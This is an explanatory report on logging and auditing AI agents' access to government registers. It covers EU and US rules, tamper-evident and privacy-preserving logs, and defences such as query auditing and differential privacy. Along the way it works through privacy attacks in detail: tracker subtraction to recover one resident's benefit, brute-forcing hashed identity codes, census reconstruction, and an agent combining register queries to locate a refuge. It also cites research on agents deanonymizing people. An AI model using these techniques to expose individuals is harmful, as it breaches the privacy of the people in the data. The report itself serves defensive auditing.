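These rules cover logs produced by the AI system, which are the easiest for its operator to falsify. The Act does not require the tax authority to keep its own log, which could reveal a query missing from the agent's record, because the authority is neither the provider nor the deployer. Zhao similarly objects that Article 12 requires recording but does not specify which records would settle a particular claim, or who should write them.

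Standards may fill in some details. In September 2026, a European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval, and an international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft. Article 12 itself does not require tamper evidence.

Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. The applicant would learn that the office uses an agent, but not which queries it made. The woman whose address the agent requested without reason would probably learn nothing, because the office made no decision about her.

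A citizen who uses her own agent for private purposes has no deployer duties, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If she lets the agent read her tax record, the tax authority's log may be the only lasting evidence of what the agent did.

### The postponed dates

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, which include the benefits agent, and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The European Union said it delayed the rules because the technical standards were late, as were the national authorities that will enforce the rules.

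An agent already in service before 2 December 2027 may have longer to comply. The Act covers older systems only if their design changes significantly after that date, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. If the benefits agent has been running since March 2026 and its design stays the same, its logging duties under the Act begin in August 2030. Replacing its language model might count as a significant change and bring that date forward.

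The postponement does not affect the GDPR or the Law Enforcement Directive, which already apply.

### The American accounting of disclosures

The US Privacy Act of 1974 is in some ways more specific than these newer rules. When a federal agency discloses a person's record to someone outside the agency, it must generally record the date, nature and purpose of the disclosure, and the recipient's name and address. It must keep this "accounting" for at least five years or for the life of the record, whichever is longer. People can ask to see the accounting of their own records, except for certain disclosures to law enforcement.

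If the Social Security Administration supplied income data to a city's benefits agent, it would have to record the city and the purpose, but not the agent. The body that releases the data must keep this accounting, which makes it more reliable than an account from the agent's own software. However, the accounting leaves out look-ups by agency staff who need the record for their work, so it would not normally list an agent that the administration used internally. The Act also protects only US citizens and permanent residents.

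| Rule | Who keeps the log | Minimum period | Does it cover the benefits agent? | Tamper evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 25 | police and other criminal justice authorities | none stated | no | not mentioned |
| GDPR | any controller, by implication | none stated | yes | only if appropriate to the risk |
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | provider | six months | probably, from December 2027 or later | not mentioned |
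| AI Act, Article 26 | deployer | six months | probably, from December 2027 or later | not mentioned |
| US Privacy Act | federal agency that discloses the record | five years | only data from a federal agency | not mentioned |

### What a log reveals

An access log can reveal secrets without containing any of the data consulted. If an addiction clinic queries the health register about a man, the clinic's name and his identity code already suggest why. An entry showing that the police requested someone's address may damage that person's reputation even if they were only a witness.

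An agent's full trace is even more revealing, because it may contain every record and letter the agent read. The German pilot system processed 1.3 million tokens per application. At that rate, 1,000 applications would produce several gigabytes of text about people's homes and finances.

The office can reduce this risk by keeping two logs. It could keep the short access entries for several years, but restrict the full traces to fewer people and delete them much sooner. If the agent is high-risk, the office would have to keep any automatically generated trace for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise.

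### Deleting entries from an append-only log

Data protection law requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need, but a tamper-evident log is supposed to expose deletions. Individual erasure requests are less of a problem, because the GDPR's right to erasure does not apply where an organisation needs the data to meet a legal duty or to handle legal claims. An official who looked up a neighbour could not use this right to have the record of the search deleted.

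The conflict arises mainly when the retention period ends. A register holder could delete an entry's content and keep only its digest. The hash chain or Merkle tree would still pass its check, because later calculations use the digest. But if someone can guess the content from the digest, the personal data has not really been deleted.

Another method is to start a new log each month and eventually delete the whole month's log. Witnesses can keep the old checkpoints, which contain no names. However, all of a month's entries then have to be deleted on the same date. Under the Law Enforcement Directive, an authority must restrict the use of data instead of erasing it if the data must be kept as evidence. The authority would therefore have to copy out any entry needed in court, together with its inclusion proof, before deleting that month's log.

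### Why a hash does not hide an identity code

A digest of a long, random text reveals almost nothing about the text. Identity codes are short and follow a pattern. An Estonian code consists of a digit for sex and century, a date of birth, a three-digit serial number and a check digit that follows from the rest. For people born within a span of 100 years, there are about 73 million possible codes:

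36,525 dates × 2 sexes × 1,000 serial numbers ≈ 73 million

Anyone holding a digest can hash each code and look for a match. At 370,000 hashes a second, the speed that Ansper and colleagues calculated for a modest processor in 2013, this takes just over three minutes. An income between zero and 10,000 euros has only a million possible values, counted in cents, and the same processor could test them all in three seconds.

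*Verifiable Auditing of Access to Confidential Data* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2018) recommends using a key derivation function for short identifiers because it deliberately makes each guess slow. If one guess took a tenth of a second, one processor would need 85 days to test every Estonian code, but a thousand processors would still finish in about two hours.

It is safer to add a long random value to each code before hashing it, as with the list of applicants in the agent's grant. The register holder can store the value separately and delete it when the retention period ends, leaving the digest in the log. Until then, an auditor needs both the random value and the original data to check the entry, so if either is lost, the entry can no longer be checked. X-Road's metadata-only logging has a similar drawback, because it protects privacy by discarding content that the signature check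 needs.

### Destroying the key instead of the entry

A register holder can use encryption to keep the content in the log and make it unreadable later. The holder encrypts each entry with a separate key and builds the hash chain over the encrypted entries. When an entry expires, the holder destroys its key. The encrypted text stays in place, so the chain remains intact.

A separate 32-byte key for each of the agent's 1.1 million queries a year would take up only about 35 megabytes. A single key for each month would be simpler, but then the register holder could not make one entry unreadable without losing the rest of that month's entries.

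Destroying keys securely is harder than storing them. The register holder has to remove every copy, including those in backups, and cannot prove to an outsider that no copy survives. Someone who saved the encrypted entries might also read them if the encryption later fails. A data protection authority may therefore hesitate to treat destroying a key as equivalent to erasure.

The method also gives a dishonest register holder a new way to hide misuse. If it destroyed the key to the 03:42 address query after a week, the log would still pass every integrity check, but nobody could read the entry. The register holder should therefore record each key's destruction and the rule that required it. An outside body could also hold part of each key until the key is due to be destroyed, so that if the register holder destroyed its own part early, there would be evidence that the part was missing.

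### Entries that only the data subject can link

Even when log entries are encrypted, a reader can count an applicant's entries and see when they appeared if they all carry the same label. *Distributed Privacy-Preserving Transparency Logging* (Pulls, Peeters and Wouters, 2013) describes a log design that also hides which entries belong to the same person.

The organisation that uses the applicant's data encrypts each log entry with her public key, so only she can read it. It also labels each entry with a value calculated from a secret. The applicant knows the starting secret, so she can calculate all her labels and collect the entries. To everyone else, the labels look like unrelated random strings. The secret changes after every entry, like the keys in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, so an intruder who takes over the log server cannot link the older entries.

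The design also covers data that passes between organisations. If the benefits office passes her data to the contractor, the contractor receives a new public key derived from hers. The two organisations' logs then contain different keys. She can derive the private keys for both, but an outsider who obtains both logs cannot use the keys to match her entries.

Because each person can read only their own entries, an auditor cannot search the log for suspicious patterns. If an applicant never looks at her entries, or loses her key, nobody else can check them for her. Figuera's encrypted receipts have the same weakness unless a regulator also receives a key.

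### Auditing that the public can check

Hicks and colleagues designed a system called VAMS that lets an auditor read every log entry while each person can find only their own. The design was motivated partly by UK police access to communications data, such as records of who called whom. Police made about 750,000 requests a year, and an independent commissioner reviewed them only afterwards. Some urgent requests had only oral approval at first, so software could not reject every request that lacked documents.

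In VAMS, each log entry has an identifier that looks random:

identifier = Enc(a, d ‖ n)

Here, a is a private identifier that the requesting organisation uses for the person, d is one that the data provider uses, and n is a counter that changes with each request. The system encrypts d and n together, using a key derived from a. An income query would work as follows:

1. The benefits office calculates the identifier, encrypts the details so that the applicant and the auditor can read them, and adds the signed request to the log.
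2. The tax authority checks that the request is in the log, then answers it.
3. The applicant calculates the identifiers for successive values of n and looks them up until she finds no entry.
4. The auditor decrypts and reviews all the requests.

The log is complete only if the tax authority refuses unlogged requests. Hicks and colleagues assume that the requesting organisation and the data provider do not collude, since together they could exchange data without using the log. The tax authority should also check that the office has not skipped a counter value, because the applicant might stop at the gap and miss later entries.

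The scheme works for people who already deal with both organisations. The woman whose address the agent requested never applied for housing support, so she would not know the office's private identifier for her and could not find the entry that matters most to her. A state could solve this by giving every person a secret from which an app derives an identifier for each organisation. With Estonia's 725 X-Road members and the 22 registers now in the data tracker, the app would have to check nearly 16,000 member-register pairs.

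Hicks and colleagues built two prototypes on small cloud servers. One used Hyperledger Fabric, software for private blockchains, and the other used Trillian, which generalises the log design of Certificate Transparency:

| | Hyperledger Fabric | Trillian |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a request | 65 milliseconds | 35 milliseconds |
| Retrieving a request | 66 milliseconds | 14 milliseconds |
| Maximum requests per second | 40 | 102 |
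| How a person verifies an entry | replays the whole blockchain | checks a short Merkle proof |

The app could check all 16,000 pairs, at 14 milliseconds each, in under four minutes. Trillian can also prove that no entry exists for an identifier, so the log server cannot hide an entry by returning an empty answer.

Both prototypes could easily handle the UK police requests, which averaged one every nine seconds during working hours, and the benefits agent, which works at almost the same rate. Estonia's national exchange, X-Road, carried 133 million queries in one month, an average of about 51 a second. That average exceeds the Fabric prototype's limit and is half of Trillian's, and the rate would be higher during busy hours.

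VAMS also lets the public check an auditor's statistics without seeing the underlying requests. The method adapts ThreeBallot, a voting system designed by the cryptographer Ronald Rivest. Suppose an auditor reports that 300 of 1,000 requests were urgent. For each request, the auditor publishes three anonymous "shares". An urgent request has two shares marked "urgent" and one marked "not urgent", while a non-urgent request has the reverse. The total number of "urgent" marks is

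2 × 300 + 1 × 700 = 1,300

Anyone can subtract the 1,000 requests from the 1,300 marks and get 300. One share doesn't reveal whether a particular request was urgent, but the person concerned can recognise all three of her shares and check that the auditor marked them correctly.

Each share can cover several yes-or-no facts, but more facts make it easier to work out which shares belong together. Hicks and colleagues calculate that with 10,000 people and an attacker who already knows one of someone's three shares, the chance of reconstructing the full record stays below 0.01% for up to 14 facts. If the attacker knows two shares, the limit falls to six.

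The public can count single facts exactly but has to estimate combinations of facts from the shares. In a simulated set of one million records, the error fell below 2% for pairs of facts that occurred together in about 11% of records, but was larger for rarer pairs. Misuse by an agent should be rare, so an estimate of requests that were both automated and unjustified could be badly wrong. The auditor can avoid this by treating "automated and unjustified" as a single yes-or-no fact.

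## What combined answers reveal that single log entries do not

Suppose a town's benefits register provides totals for groups of residents but rejects queries about fewer than ten people. An AI agent asks for the total monthly benefits of the 41 residents of one street and gets the answer 18,450 euros. It then asks for the same total without women born in 1951. Only one woman on the street was born that year, so the second total, 17,930 euros, covers 40 people.

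18,450 − 17,930 = 520

The woman therefore receives 520 euros a month. Both groups were well above the minimum size. Both log entries are accurate and validly signed, but neither names her. Estonia's data tracker would not show her either query, because it searches for her identity code and neither query contained it.

This is an inference attack, in which someone learns a protected fact by combining answers that the rules allow individually. It can happen unintentionally. An agent writing a report on poverty among older women could send both queries for a good reason, and anyone who later obtained the two totals could subtract one from the other.

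### Trackers

A register holder could also refuse questions about very large groups, since anyone could otherwise subtract the answer for "everyone except this woman" from the answer for "everyone". *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that limiting both the smallest and largest group sizes rarely helps. Its example is a fictional university department with 12 employees, whose database answers only questions about groups of two to ten.

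An attacker wants the salary of an employee named Dodd and knows that she is the only female professor of computer science. The database does not return the total salary for female professors of computer science because that group has one member. The attacker instead asks for the total salary of all women and the total for women who are not professors of computer science. The first is $90,000 for five people and the second is $75,000 for four, so Dodd earns $15,000. The group of four is called an individual tracker, and the attacker needs a new one for each target.

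A general tracker works for every target. If the database holds n people and refuses groups smaller than k or larger than n − k, any group T with between 2k and n − 2k members will do. The total q for a small forbidden group C is then

q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(everyone)

Members of C belong to both of the first two groups, and everyone else belongs to exactly one, so adding the totals for those groups and subtracting the total for everyone leaves the total for C. The attacker gets the total for everyone by adding q(T) and q(not T). With men as the tracker, salaries total $119,000 for "men or Dodd", $90,000 for "women or Dodd" and $194,000 for everyone, which again gives $15,000 for Dodd.

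In a town of 5,000 residents with a minimum group of ten, any group of 20 to 4,980 people is a general tracker, so "women" would work there too. To rule out general trackers, the town would have to raise the minimum above 1,250 people, but a much lower minimum would already block queries about a single street. Denning and colleagues also describe a pair of trackers that works for minimums up to a third of the database.

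Finding an individual tracker takes some trial and error. In one medical database, ten or fewer characteristics singled out 98 of 100 randomly chosen patients. An attacker who knows ten characteristics of a patient can find a tracker, if one exists, in at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, queries. That many queries would have been tedious for a clerk in 1979, but the benefits agent could run them in less than three hours at its usual speed.

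Denning and colleagues concluded that a database cannot offer both exact statistics for arbitrary groups and complete secrecy about individuals.

### Reconstruction from inexact answers

A register can make its answers less exact by adding a small random error to each one. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that small errors are not enough if the attacker can ask many questions. Their theorem concerns a database in which each of n people has one secret yes-or-no value, such as whether they receive disability benefit. The attacker may choose any group and learn how many of its members have a "yes", with an error of at most E. There are two versions:

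- If the attacker asks about every possible group, the answers reveal all but at most 4E of the values.
- If E is much smaller than the square root of n, the attacker can recover almost all the values from randomly chosen groups. The number of queries needed grows only slightly faster than n, and an ordinary computer can do the calculation.

In the proof of the first version, the attacker looks for any list of guesses whose counts are all within E of the register's answers. Some people may have a true value of "yes" but a guessed value of "no". The true count for this group is its size, and the guessed count is zero. Both counts are within E of the register's answer, so the group has at most 2E people. By the same argument, at most 2E people are wrongly guessed as "yes", so the list has at most 4E errors in total.

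For 1,000 residents and an error of at most five, the attacker would get at least 980 values right. But 1,000 people form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible groups, far too many to ask about, so the second version is the practical threat. An error of five is well below the square root of 1,000, which is about 32.

The theorem does not apply if the register holder answers only a few questions, adds much larger errors, or lets users choose only from fixed groups. In *Research highlights*, a blog post on such attacks, Ted summarises the risk as one that comes from many statistics that are all reasonably accurate.

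*Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) reports an attack on Diffix, a query system that adds noise to its answers, and simulations of how many queries such an attack needs. In a simulated database of 100 people, with noise that had a standard deviation of four, the average share of values reconstructed correctly passed 95% after 1,150 queries and 99% after 2,050. The benefits agent sends more queries than that in a night, about 3,000.

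### The 2010 US census

The largest test on real data used the 2010 US census. The Census Bureau had published more than 150 billion statistics on 308.7 million people. Many of these statistics described single census blocks, the smallest areas on the bureau's maps, and some blocks had only one inhabitant. The bureau had swapped the locations of some households and otherwise relied on aggregation to hide individual records.

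Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tested that protection using only 34 of the 180 published sets of tables. Several of them worked at the bureau. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* divides the attack into four steps:

1. Turn the published tables for each block into a set of equations.
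2. Use a solver to find a list of people that satisfies them.
3. Match the list with another database that contains names.
4. Read off the facts that the other database lacked.

The second step was trivial for a block in Yankton, South Dakota, with one resident. One table listed the resident as white, another as a man aged 25 to 29, and a third as not Hispanic. Bigger blocks required commercial optimisation software.

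In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one list of residents matched the tables. The attacker can confirm this without seeing confidential data. In the other inhabited blocks, every resident's sex and age group were certain, and only race and ethnicity could vary.

In the third step, the attacker used name, address, sex and date of birth to learn race and ethnicity. Abowd and colleagues focused on people who were the only ones of their sex and age group in their block and whose race or ethnicity was not the most common one there. In the blocks with a single solution, the attack could correctly infer race and ethnicity for 3.4 million such people, with 95% accuracy.

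Muralidhar (2022) disputed the attack before this paper appeared. *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* responded to the bureau's earlier figure of 179 million identified people, or 58% of the population. Muralidhar argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, each assigning different identities to the records. He considered the bureau's claim easy to refute unless there was proof that the reconstruction was unique or that most reconstructions agreed.

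Abowd and colleagues replied to Muralidhar's objection by calculating how much any two solutions could differ. For the 97 million people, there is only one solution, which answers the objection for nearly a third of the population. Across the whole country, a different solution could change at most 20.1% of the records, which limits the objection for everyone else. Extra tables limit it further. Adding two raised the number of people with a unique solution from 82.9 million to 97.2 million.

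Other critics argued that the attack was no better than guessing. If nearly everyone in a block is white, an attacker who guesses "white" will usually be right without any reconstruction. The reply therefore focuses on people who differ from their neighbours, because guessing the most common answer is always wrong for them. Across the tests, accuracy for these people ranged from 60.3% to 95.4%.

Two things still limit the attack. The reconstruction recovers the records after swapping, so even an exact copy puts some households in the wrong place. The attacker also needs good outside data, and only 37% of the records in the commercial databases used for the test matched the census on person, block, sex and age group. A government agency with its own registers would have much better data.

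### Checking each new query against past answers

A register can use query auditing instead of adding errors to its answers. It compares each new query with those it has already answered and refuses the new one if the combination would expose someone. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, distinguish offline auditing, which finds exposures afterwards, from online auditing, which decides whether to answer each query.

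Comparing queries in pairs would catch the subtraction that revealed the woman's 520 euros, because the two groups differ by one person. It would miss the following attack. Suppose the woman has two separate groups of 20 neighbours, whose benefits total 9,000 and 8,900 euros, and the agent asks for these totals:

| Group | People | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The woman and the first 20 neighbours | 21 | 9,520 euros |
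| The woman and the other 20 neighbours | 21 | 9,420 euros |
| All 40 neighbours without her | 40 | 17,900 euros |

Adding the first two totals and subtracting the third gives 1,040 euros, which is twice her benefit. Any two of these groups differ by at least 21 people, so an auditor who compared the answers only in pairs would miss this. The auditor therefore has to consider all past answers together. This is manageable for totals of amounts that could be any number, because each answer is a linear equation and standard algebra shows whether the equations determine anyone's value.

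Yes-or-no facts are harder. Take four residents, called w, x, y and z, and suppose the register has disclosed how many in each of these groups receive disability benefit:

x + y + w = 1

y + z = 1

x + z = 1

Each value must be 0 or 1, so the equations have only one solution. They would have many if fractions were allowed. The last two equations make x and y equal. If both were 1, the first total would be at least 2, so both must be 0. Then w and z must be 1, which reveals the values for all four residents.

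A simple way to find such cases is to try every combination of zeros and ones, but the 41 residents of the street have about 2.2 trillion combinations, and each additional resident doubles the number. Jon Kleinberg, Christos Papadimitriou and Prabhakar Raghavan proved in 2000 that the problem is coNP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The solver's success with the census tables suggests that many real cases are easier than the worst one. A register could also use a cautious shortcut that Shmatikov attributes to the same three researchers. Nobody is exposed if each person can be paired with someone who has the opposite value and appears in exactly the same queries, because swapping the two would leave every answer unchanged. However, a register using this test will refuse some harmless queries.

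### When a refusal reveals the answer

A single answer about yes-or-no facts can expose a whole group. If a register reports that all 12 tenants in a building receive disability benefit, it reveals the benefit status of each one. An auditor could check the true answer and refuse to release it, but because the refusal depends on that answer, it would also reveal something about it.

An auditor's refusal to answer a question can disclose the data it was meant to protect. Suppose the register has already disclosed that three residents receive 1,500 euros in benefits between them, and the agent now asks for the highest of the three benefits. An answer of 700 euros would not reveal who received 700. The answer exposes someone only if the highest benefit is 500 euros, because then all three must receive exactly 500. So if the auditor refuses, the agent knows that each resident receives 500 euros.

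The log entry for this query would say "refused". A reviewer who assumes that only answers release data would skip it.

In 2005 Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim proposed simulatable auditing to stop this leak. The auditor decides whether to allow a new question using only that question and the earlier questions and answers, not the true answer. It refuses if any answer consistent with the earlier ones would expose someone. For example, after a total of 1,500 euros has been disclosed, a maximum of 500 is possible and would expose someone, so the auditor refuses to disclose the maximum whatever its true value. The agent learns nothing from the refusal because it could have predicted it from what it already knew.

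The rule blocks many useful answers. When someone asks how many tenants in a building receive disability benefit, "all of them" is always a possible answer at first, and it would expose every tenant, so a strict auditor would have to refuse the count for every building. Kenthapadi and colleagues therefore also considered a looser rule, under which the auditor refuses only if exposure is likely enough. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposes another mechanism that prevents refusals from leaking information and handles totals, maximums and minimums together.

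A simulatable auditor also makes a log easier to check, because a reader with the questions, the answers and the rule can repeat every decision without access to the register's data.

### Differential privacy as a running account

Query auditing tries to find out whether particular answers expose a person. Differential privacy instead sets a limit on how much any one person's record can influence the answers. A procedure M for answering queries is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible answers,

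Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Epsilon (ε) measures privacy loss. At ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so a person's record can make any answer at most 10.5% more likely than a different record would.

The usual way to achieve this for a total is to add random noise whose typical size is the largest possible effect of one person, divided by ε. If nobody can receive more than 2,000 euros a month, this gives 2,000 / 0.1 = 20,000 euros. The same noise matters less as the group grows. The table uses an average benefit of 450 euros, as on the street:

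| People in the group | True total | Typical noise as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 18,450 euros | 108% |
| 1,000 | 450,000 euros | 4.4% |
| 50,000 | 22.5 million euros | 0.09% |

The total is still accurate for a city but useless for the street. The difference between the totals for 41 and 40 people is also too inaccurate to reveal the woman's 520 euros.

If the agent repeated the same question many times and received new noise each time, it could average the noise away. The register therefore keeps a running total of the privacy loss. Under basic composition, the losses add up, so 100 queries at 0.1 each give a total of at most 10. The factor is then e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which offers practically no protection. A more precise calculation that allows a roughly one-in-a-million chance of a larger loss gives about 6.3 for the same queries, which is still a weak guarantee.

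When the account reaches its limit, the register has to stop answering new questions about that data. It can still repeat an old answer, with the same noise, without adding to the account, so a register should store its answers and check them before computing a new one.

Meeting the definition does not prevent every unwelcome inference. If statistics show that most residents of a street are poor, a reader may assume that a particular resident is poor, even if the register does not contain her record. Abowd and colleagues argue that disclosure control should prevent only inferences that an attacker could not make without the person's own data.

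The US Census Bureau used a differentially private system for the 2020 census. Abowd and colleagues compared it with suppressing figures and with stronger swapping, and found that only this system defeated their attack and kept the data accurate enough to redraw voting districts. On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce put its future in doubt by banning "noise infusion", the class of methods that add random errors, in all data products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) reports that the order took effect immediately, without a chance for public comment. APDU, an association of data users, expects less privacy, less usable data or both, according to its guide *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026).

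Even without such a ban, differential privacy is unsuitable for deciding one person's claim. A caseworker needs an answer that depends entirely on the applicant's record, and the definition of differential privacy forbids that. If the tax register added noise at ε = 0.1 to incomes of up to 10,000 euros, the typical error would be 100,000 euros, and the applicant's 1,400 euros would be impossible to make out. The benefits agent's nightly queries need exact answers, so protection has to come from the limits in the agent's grant and from someone checking the log. A disclosure account suits an agent that compiles statistics from the same registers.

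### Registers with separate logs

Exact answers about individuals can also reveal more in combination. Suppose the population register hides a woman's address from most public bodies because her former partner has threatened her. An agent that plans school transport looks up her child's school in the education register and the family's clinic in the health register. It then searches the property register for buildings near both that belong to a women's refuge. Each register may allow its query, even though the answers together may point to a single building.

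Each register holder sees one ordinary query in its log, and only the requesting organisation holds all three answers. A reviewer could collect the three entries if each register had logged the same grant identifier, but would still have to recognise that the combination pointed to an address.

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) tests AI agents for this kind of problem in controlled, synthetic scenarios. Each scenario divides information among several "defender" agents so that none of them can see the sensitive fact, such as a person's identity or medical condition, and someone can correctly infer it only by combining their answers.

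The attacking agent in the test receives a correct plan in general terms and decides which defender to ask and how to phrase each question. Supplying the plan prevents a poor strategy from hiding the risk, so the test approximates the most that a skilled attacker could learn. A real agent might not think of the plan, and the results would overstate the risk from an agent with no reason to look for one. A government could use the same design before connecting an agent to several registers. It could hide an invented person's address across test copies of the registers, give the agent a good plan, and check whether the registers' rules stop the agent from finding the address.

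### Several agents that share answers

Limits on individual agents do not restrict what the agents can learn together. One agent could ask for the total benefits of the 41 residents, and a second, working for another department, could ask for the total for the 40. Each query is harmless on its own, but if the agents share their answers or write them to the same file, either can subtract one total from the other.

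*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analyses this mathematically for agents that work in sequence, each building on the output of the one before. It measures an agent's leakage by the mutual information between its output Oᵢ and the sensitive data Sᵢ that it holds, which is the amount that a reader of the output learns about the data. A designer can set a limit for each agent:

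I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ εᵢ

Here εᵢ is a limit on information, not the ε of differential privacy. The analysis shows that even if every agent stays within its limit, the whole system can leak significantly more than these limits suggest, because later agents reuse and transform earlier agents' output. A contractor's statement that each of its agents passed a privacy test is therefore weak evidence that the agents protect privacy as a group.

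The income checker that works for 30 municipalities, for example, could keep each client's answers separate, or it could store them together and build a combined record that none of its clients is allowed to have. The registers' logs would look the same in both cases.

### Facts that a model infers from text

A language model can also infer a protected fact without querying the register that holds it. Suppose an applicant writes to the benefits office that she can't work on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays because she spends those afternoons at the hospital and is exhausted afterwards. An agent that reads this may conclude that she is on dialysis. The health register's log has no entry, because the agent never queried the register. If the agent writes "chronic kidney disease" in its notes, the only trace is in its own files.

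A similar inference can identify the person in an anonymous record. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) tested whether agents could do this with online profiles. The researchers took profiles with known owners and had a language model remove details that directly identified the owner, such as personal web addresses and account names. They kept institutions, interests, demographic details and the names of people connected to the owner. An agent with web search then tried to identify each person from a description.

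The agents could get from an anonymous profile to a real name on their own. Earlier methods had needed considerable manual work, even when a language model extracted the clues. The test may have been easier than a real case, because these people had not been trying to hide. Someone who wants to stay anonymous is likely to mention fewer colleagues and employers.

Writing style is another clue to who wrote a text. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes an agent that uses style to assess how easily someone could identify an author. Related methods can pick the likely author from a list of candidates, check whether two texts have the same author, or estimate an author's characteristics.

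For public bodies, the risk lies mainly in documents they release after removing names, such as court decisions, complaints and case notes. An official might need days to identify one complainant by hand, while an agent could try to identify the complainants in a whole archive. A register's log would show at most that someone had exported the archive.

A similar gap appears in formal research on auditing. Fernández Anta, Milani and colleagues (2025), who study programs that share computer memory, point out that an earlier definition of auditability considered only the values that read operations return, so it ignored readers who learn a value without explicitly reading it. An office can partly close the gap in its own logs by requiring its agent to mark every fact in its notes as retrieved or inferred and to give the source. A reviewer could then at least search for inferred health conditions.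 But the agent writes these marks itself, and it may leave an inference unmarked or use it in a decision without writing it down.

### Logging the query and the people behind it

For registers that give out statistics, the first remedy is to log enough to repeat the calculation. An entry such as "total benefits, one street" does not show whether the group had 41 members or 40. To find out, a reader needs the exact text of the query and the contents of the database at the time. According to the patent *Auditing compliance with a hippocratic database*, Oracle's database software can log a query's text with its time, user details and a number identifying the state of the data.

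An auditor who has the query texts can look for exposures afterwards. In *Auditing SQL Queries*, Motwani, Nabar and Thomas (2008) define a "forbidden view", the part of a database that should have stayed confidential, and ask whether a batch of past queries is suspicious with respect to it. They consider several definitions of "suspicious", which differ in how reliably they detect disclosures and how much computation they require. If the woman's benefit were the forbidden view, an auditor could check whether the two totals are suspicious together, instead of judging each entry by itself.

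A register can also store the list of people each answer covered. At 11 digits per identity code, the list for the street's 41 residents takes 451 bytes, and one for a city of 50,000 takes 550 kilobytes. If all 3,000 queries in a night covered the whole city, the lists would fill about 1.7 gigabytes. With these lists, the register could add an entry to the data tracker for each resident of the street, but people in a city might receive thousands of nearly uninformative entries a night.

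These lists create a new privacy risk. If an agent asks how many people in a district receive treatment for addiction, the answer is a number, but the list in the log names every patient. The list may stay there for years, and more people can read the log than can open the health register. Logging only the query text is safer, but repeating the calculation then requires the old data, so the register holder would have to keep past versions of records that it should have deleted. A narrow query can also identify someone by itself, such as a query for women born in 1951 on a particular street.

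### One disclosure account for several registers

If three registers each stop at a total privacy loss of 1, someone who combines their answers could cause a loss of up to 3 for a person who appears in all of them. A shared account would add up the losses and stop at a common limit. For differentially private answers, each register would need to report only who asked, which data they queried and how much of the limit the query used, not the names of any data subjects.

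The method does not work for exact totals, because no finite ε describes them. To control exact totals, a central auditor would have to compare the questions put to all the registers, the answers, and the people covered. The auditor would then hold the kind of central database that Estonia's data tracker avoids, and an intruder who broke into it would learn more than from any single register. The calculation would also be harder, because the auditor would have to look for combinations across many kinds of data.

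Even the simpler account, with one limit shared by all users, can leak information, because a journalist whose query is refused learns that other people have been asking about the same district. One careless agent could also use up everyone's limit in a night. Separate accounts for each user avoid both problems, but users who share their answers can then learn more between them than the shared limit would have allowed.

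Register operators would also have to agree on who sets the limit, because no formula can determine how much privacy loss a given purpose justifies. A statistics office, for example, may need hundreds of accurate tables from the same data that a municipality wants for a single report.

### Limits for each principal

The third remedy is to count queries by principal, whichever agent sends them, so that an office cannot reset its count by replacing its agent. A register could, for example, allow each principal 100 statistical queries a year at ε = 0.1.

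A contractor with 30 municipal clients could still collect 30 times that number of answers. The register should therefore keep a second count for each agent operator, if the token issuer has checked the operator's name. People outside government could get around a limit by registering several companies or asking friends to send queries for them. Such limits make an attack slower and more expensive, and log-review software can look for long series of nearly identical queries. But the limits don't stop a patient attacker, who needs only two queries to learn one resident's benefit.

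Counting queries by principal creates a separate privacy risk for the people who ask. A register that counts a citizen's queries needs a lasting record of them. If several registers use the same identifier, their operators can combine the records and see that someone asked about unemployment benefits in March, debt relief in April and women's refuges in May. A journalist's queries could reveal a story before publication.

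A separate body could reduce this risk by giving each principal a fixed number of single-use tokens that registers cannot link to one another. The registers could then enforce the limit without identifying who had asked. But their logs would not show that the same agent asked the question about 41 residents and the one about 40, which an auditor needs to know to find the subtraction.

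## Reviewing logs when agents make most of the queries

A log deters misuse only if someone reads it and acts on what they find. Organisations developed their review methods for human staff, and several of the usual warning signs, such as searches for relatives or neighbours and queries outside working hours, do not apply to agents. But an agent's query can include a case number and a grant, and a program can check both for every entry.

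### How organisations review access logs now

Many reviews start with a complaint from someone who suspects a colleague or former partner of opening their file. The reviewer then has to read only the entries for that file, and the complainant can point out the ones that make no sense. But people complain only if they suspect something, and the woman whose address the benefits agent requested at 03:42 may not open the data tracker for years.

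Random samples cover everyone, but they rarely catch a single improper query. If a reviewer reads 50 of the agent's 3,000 queries from one night, the chance of finding a particular one is 1.7%. Samples are much better at catching repeated faults. If a bad software update caused 110 improper queries that night, the reviewer would have about an 85% chance of seeing at least one.

Reviewers also use rules that flag common signs of misuse, such as an official opening the file of a colleague or of someone with the same surname or address. These rules are easy to explain, but they flag many innocent look-ups of people with common surnames and miss officials who look up their neighbours. Some health services apply such screening nationally. Health boards in NHS Scotland, for example, have used FairWarning, commercial software that searches staff access to patient records for suspicious patterns.

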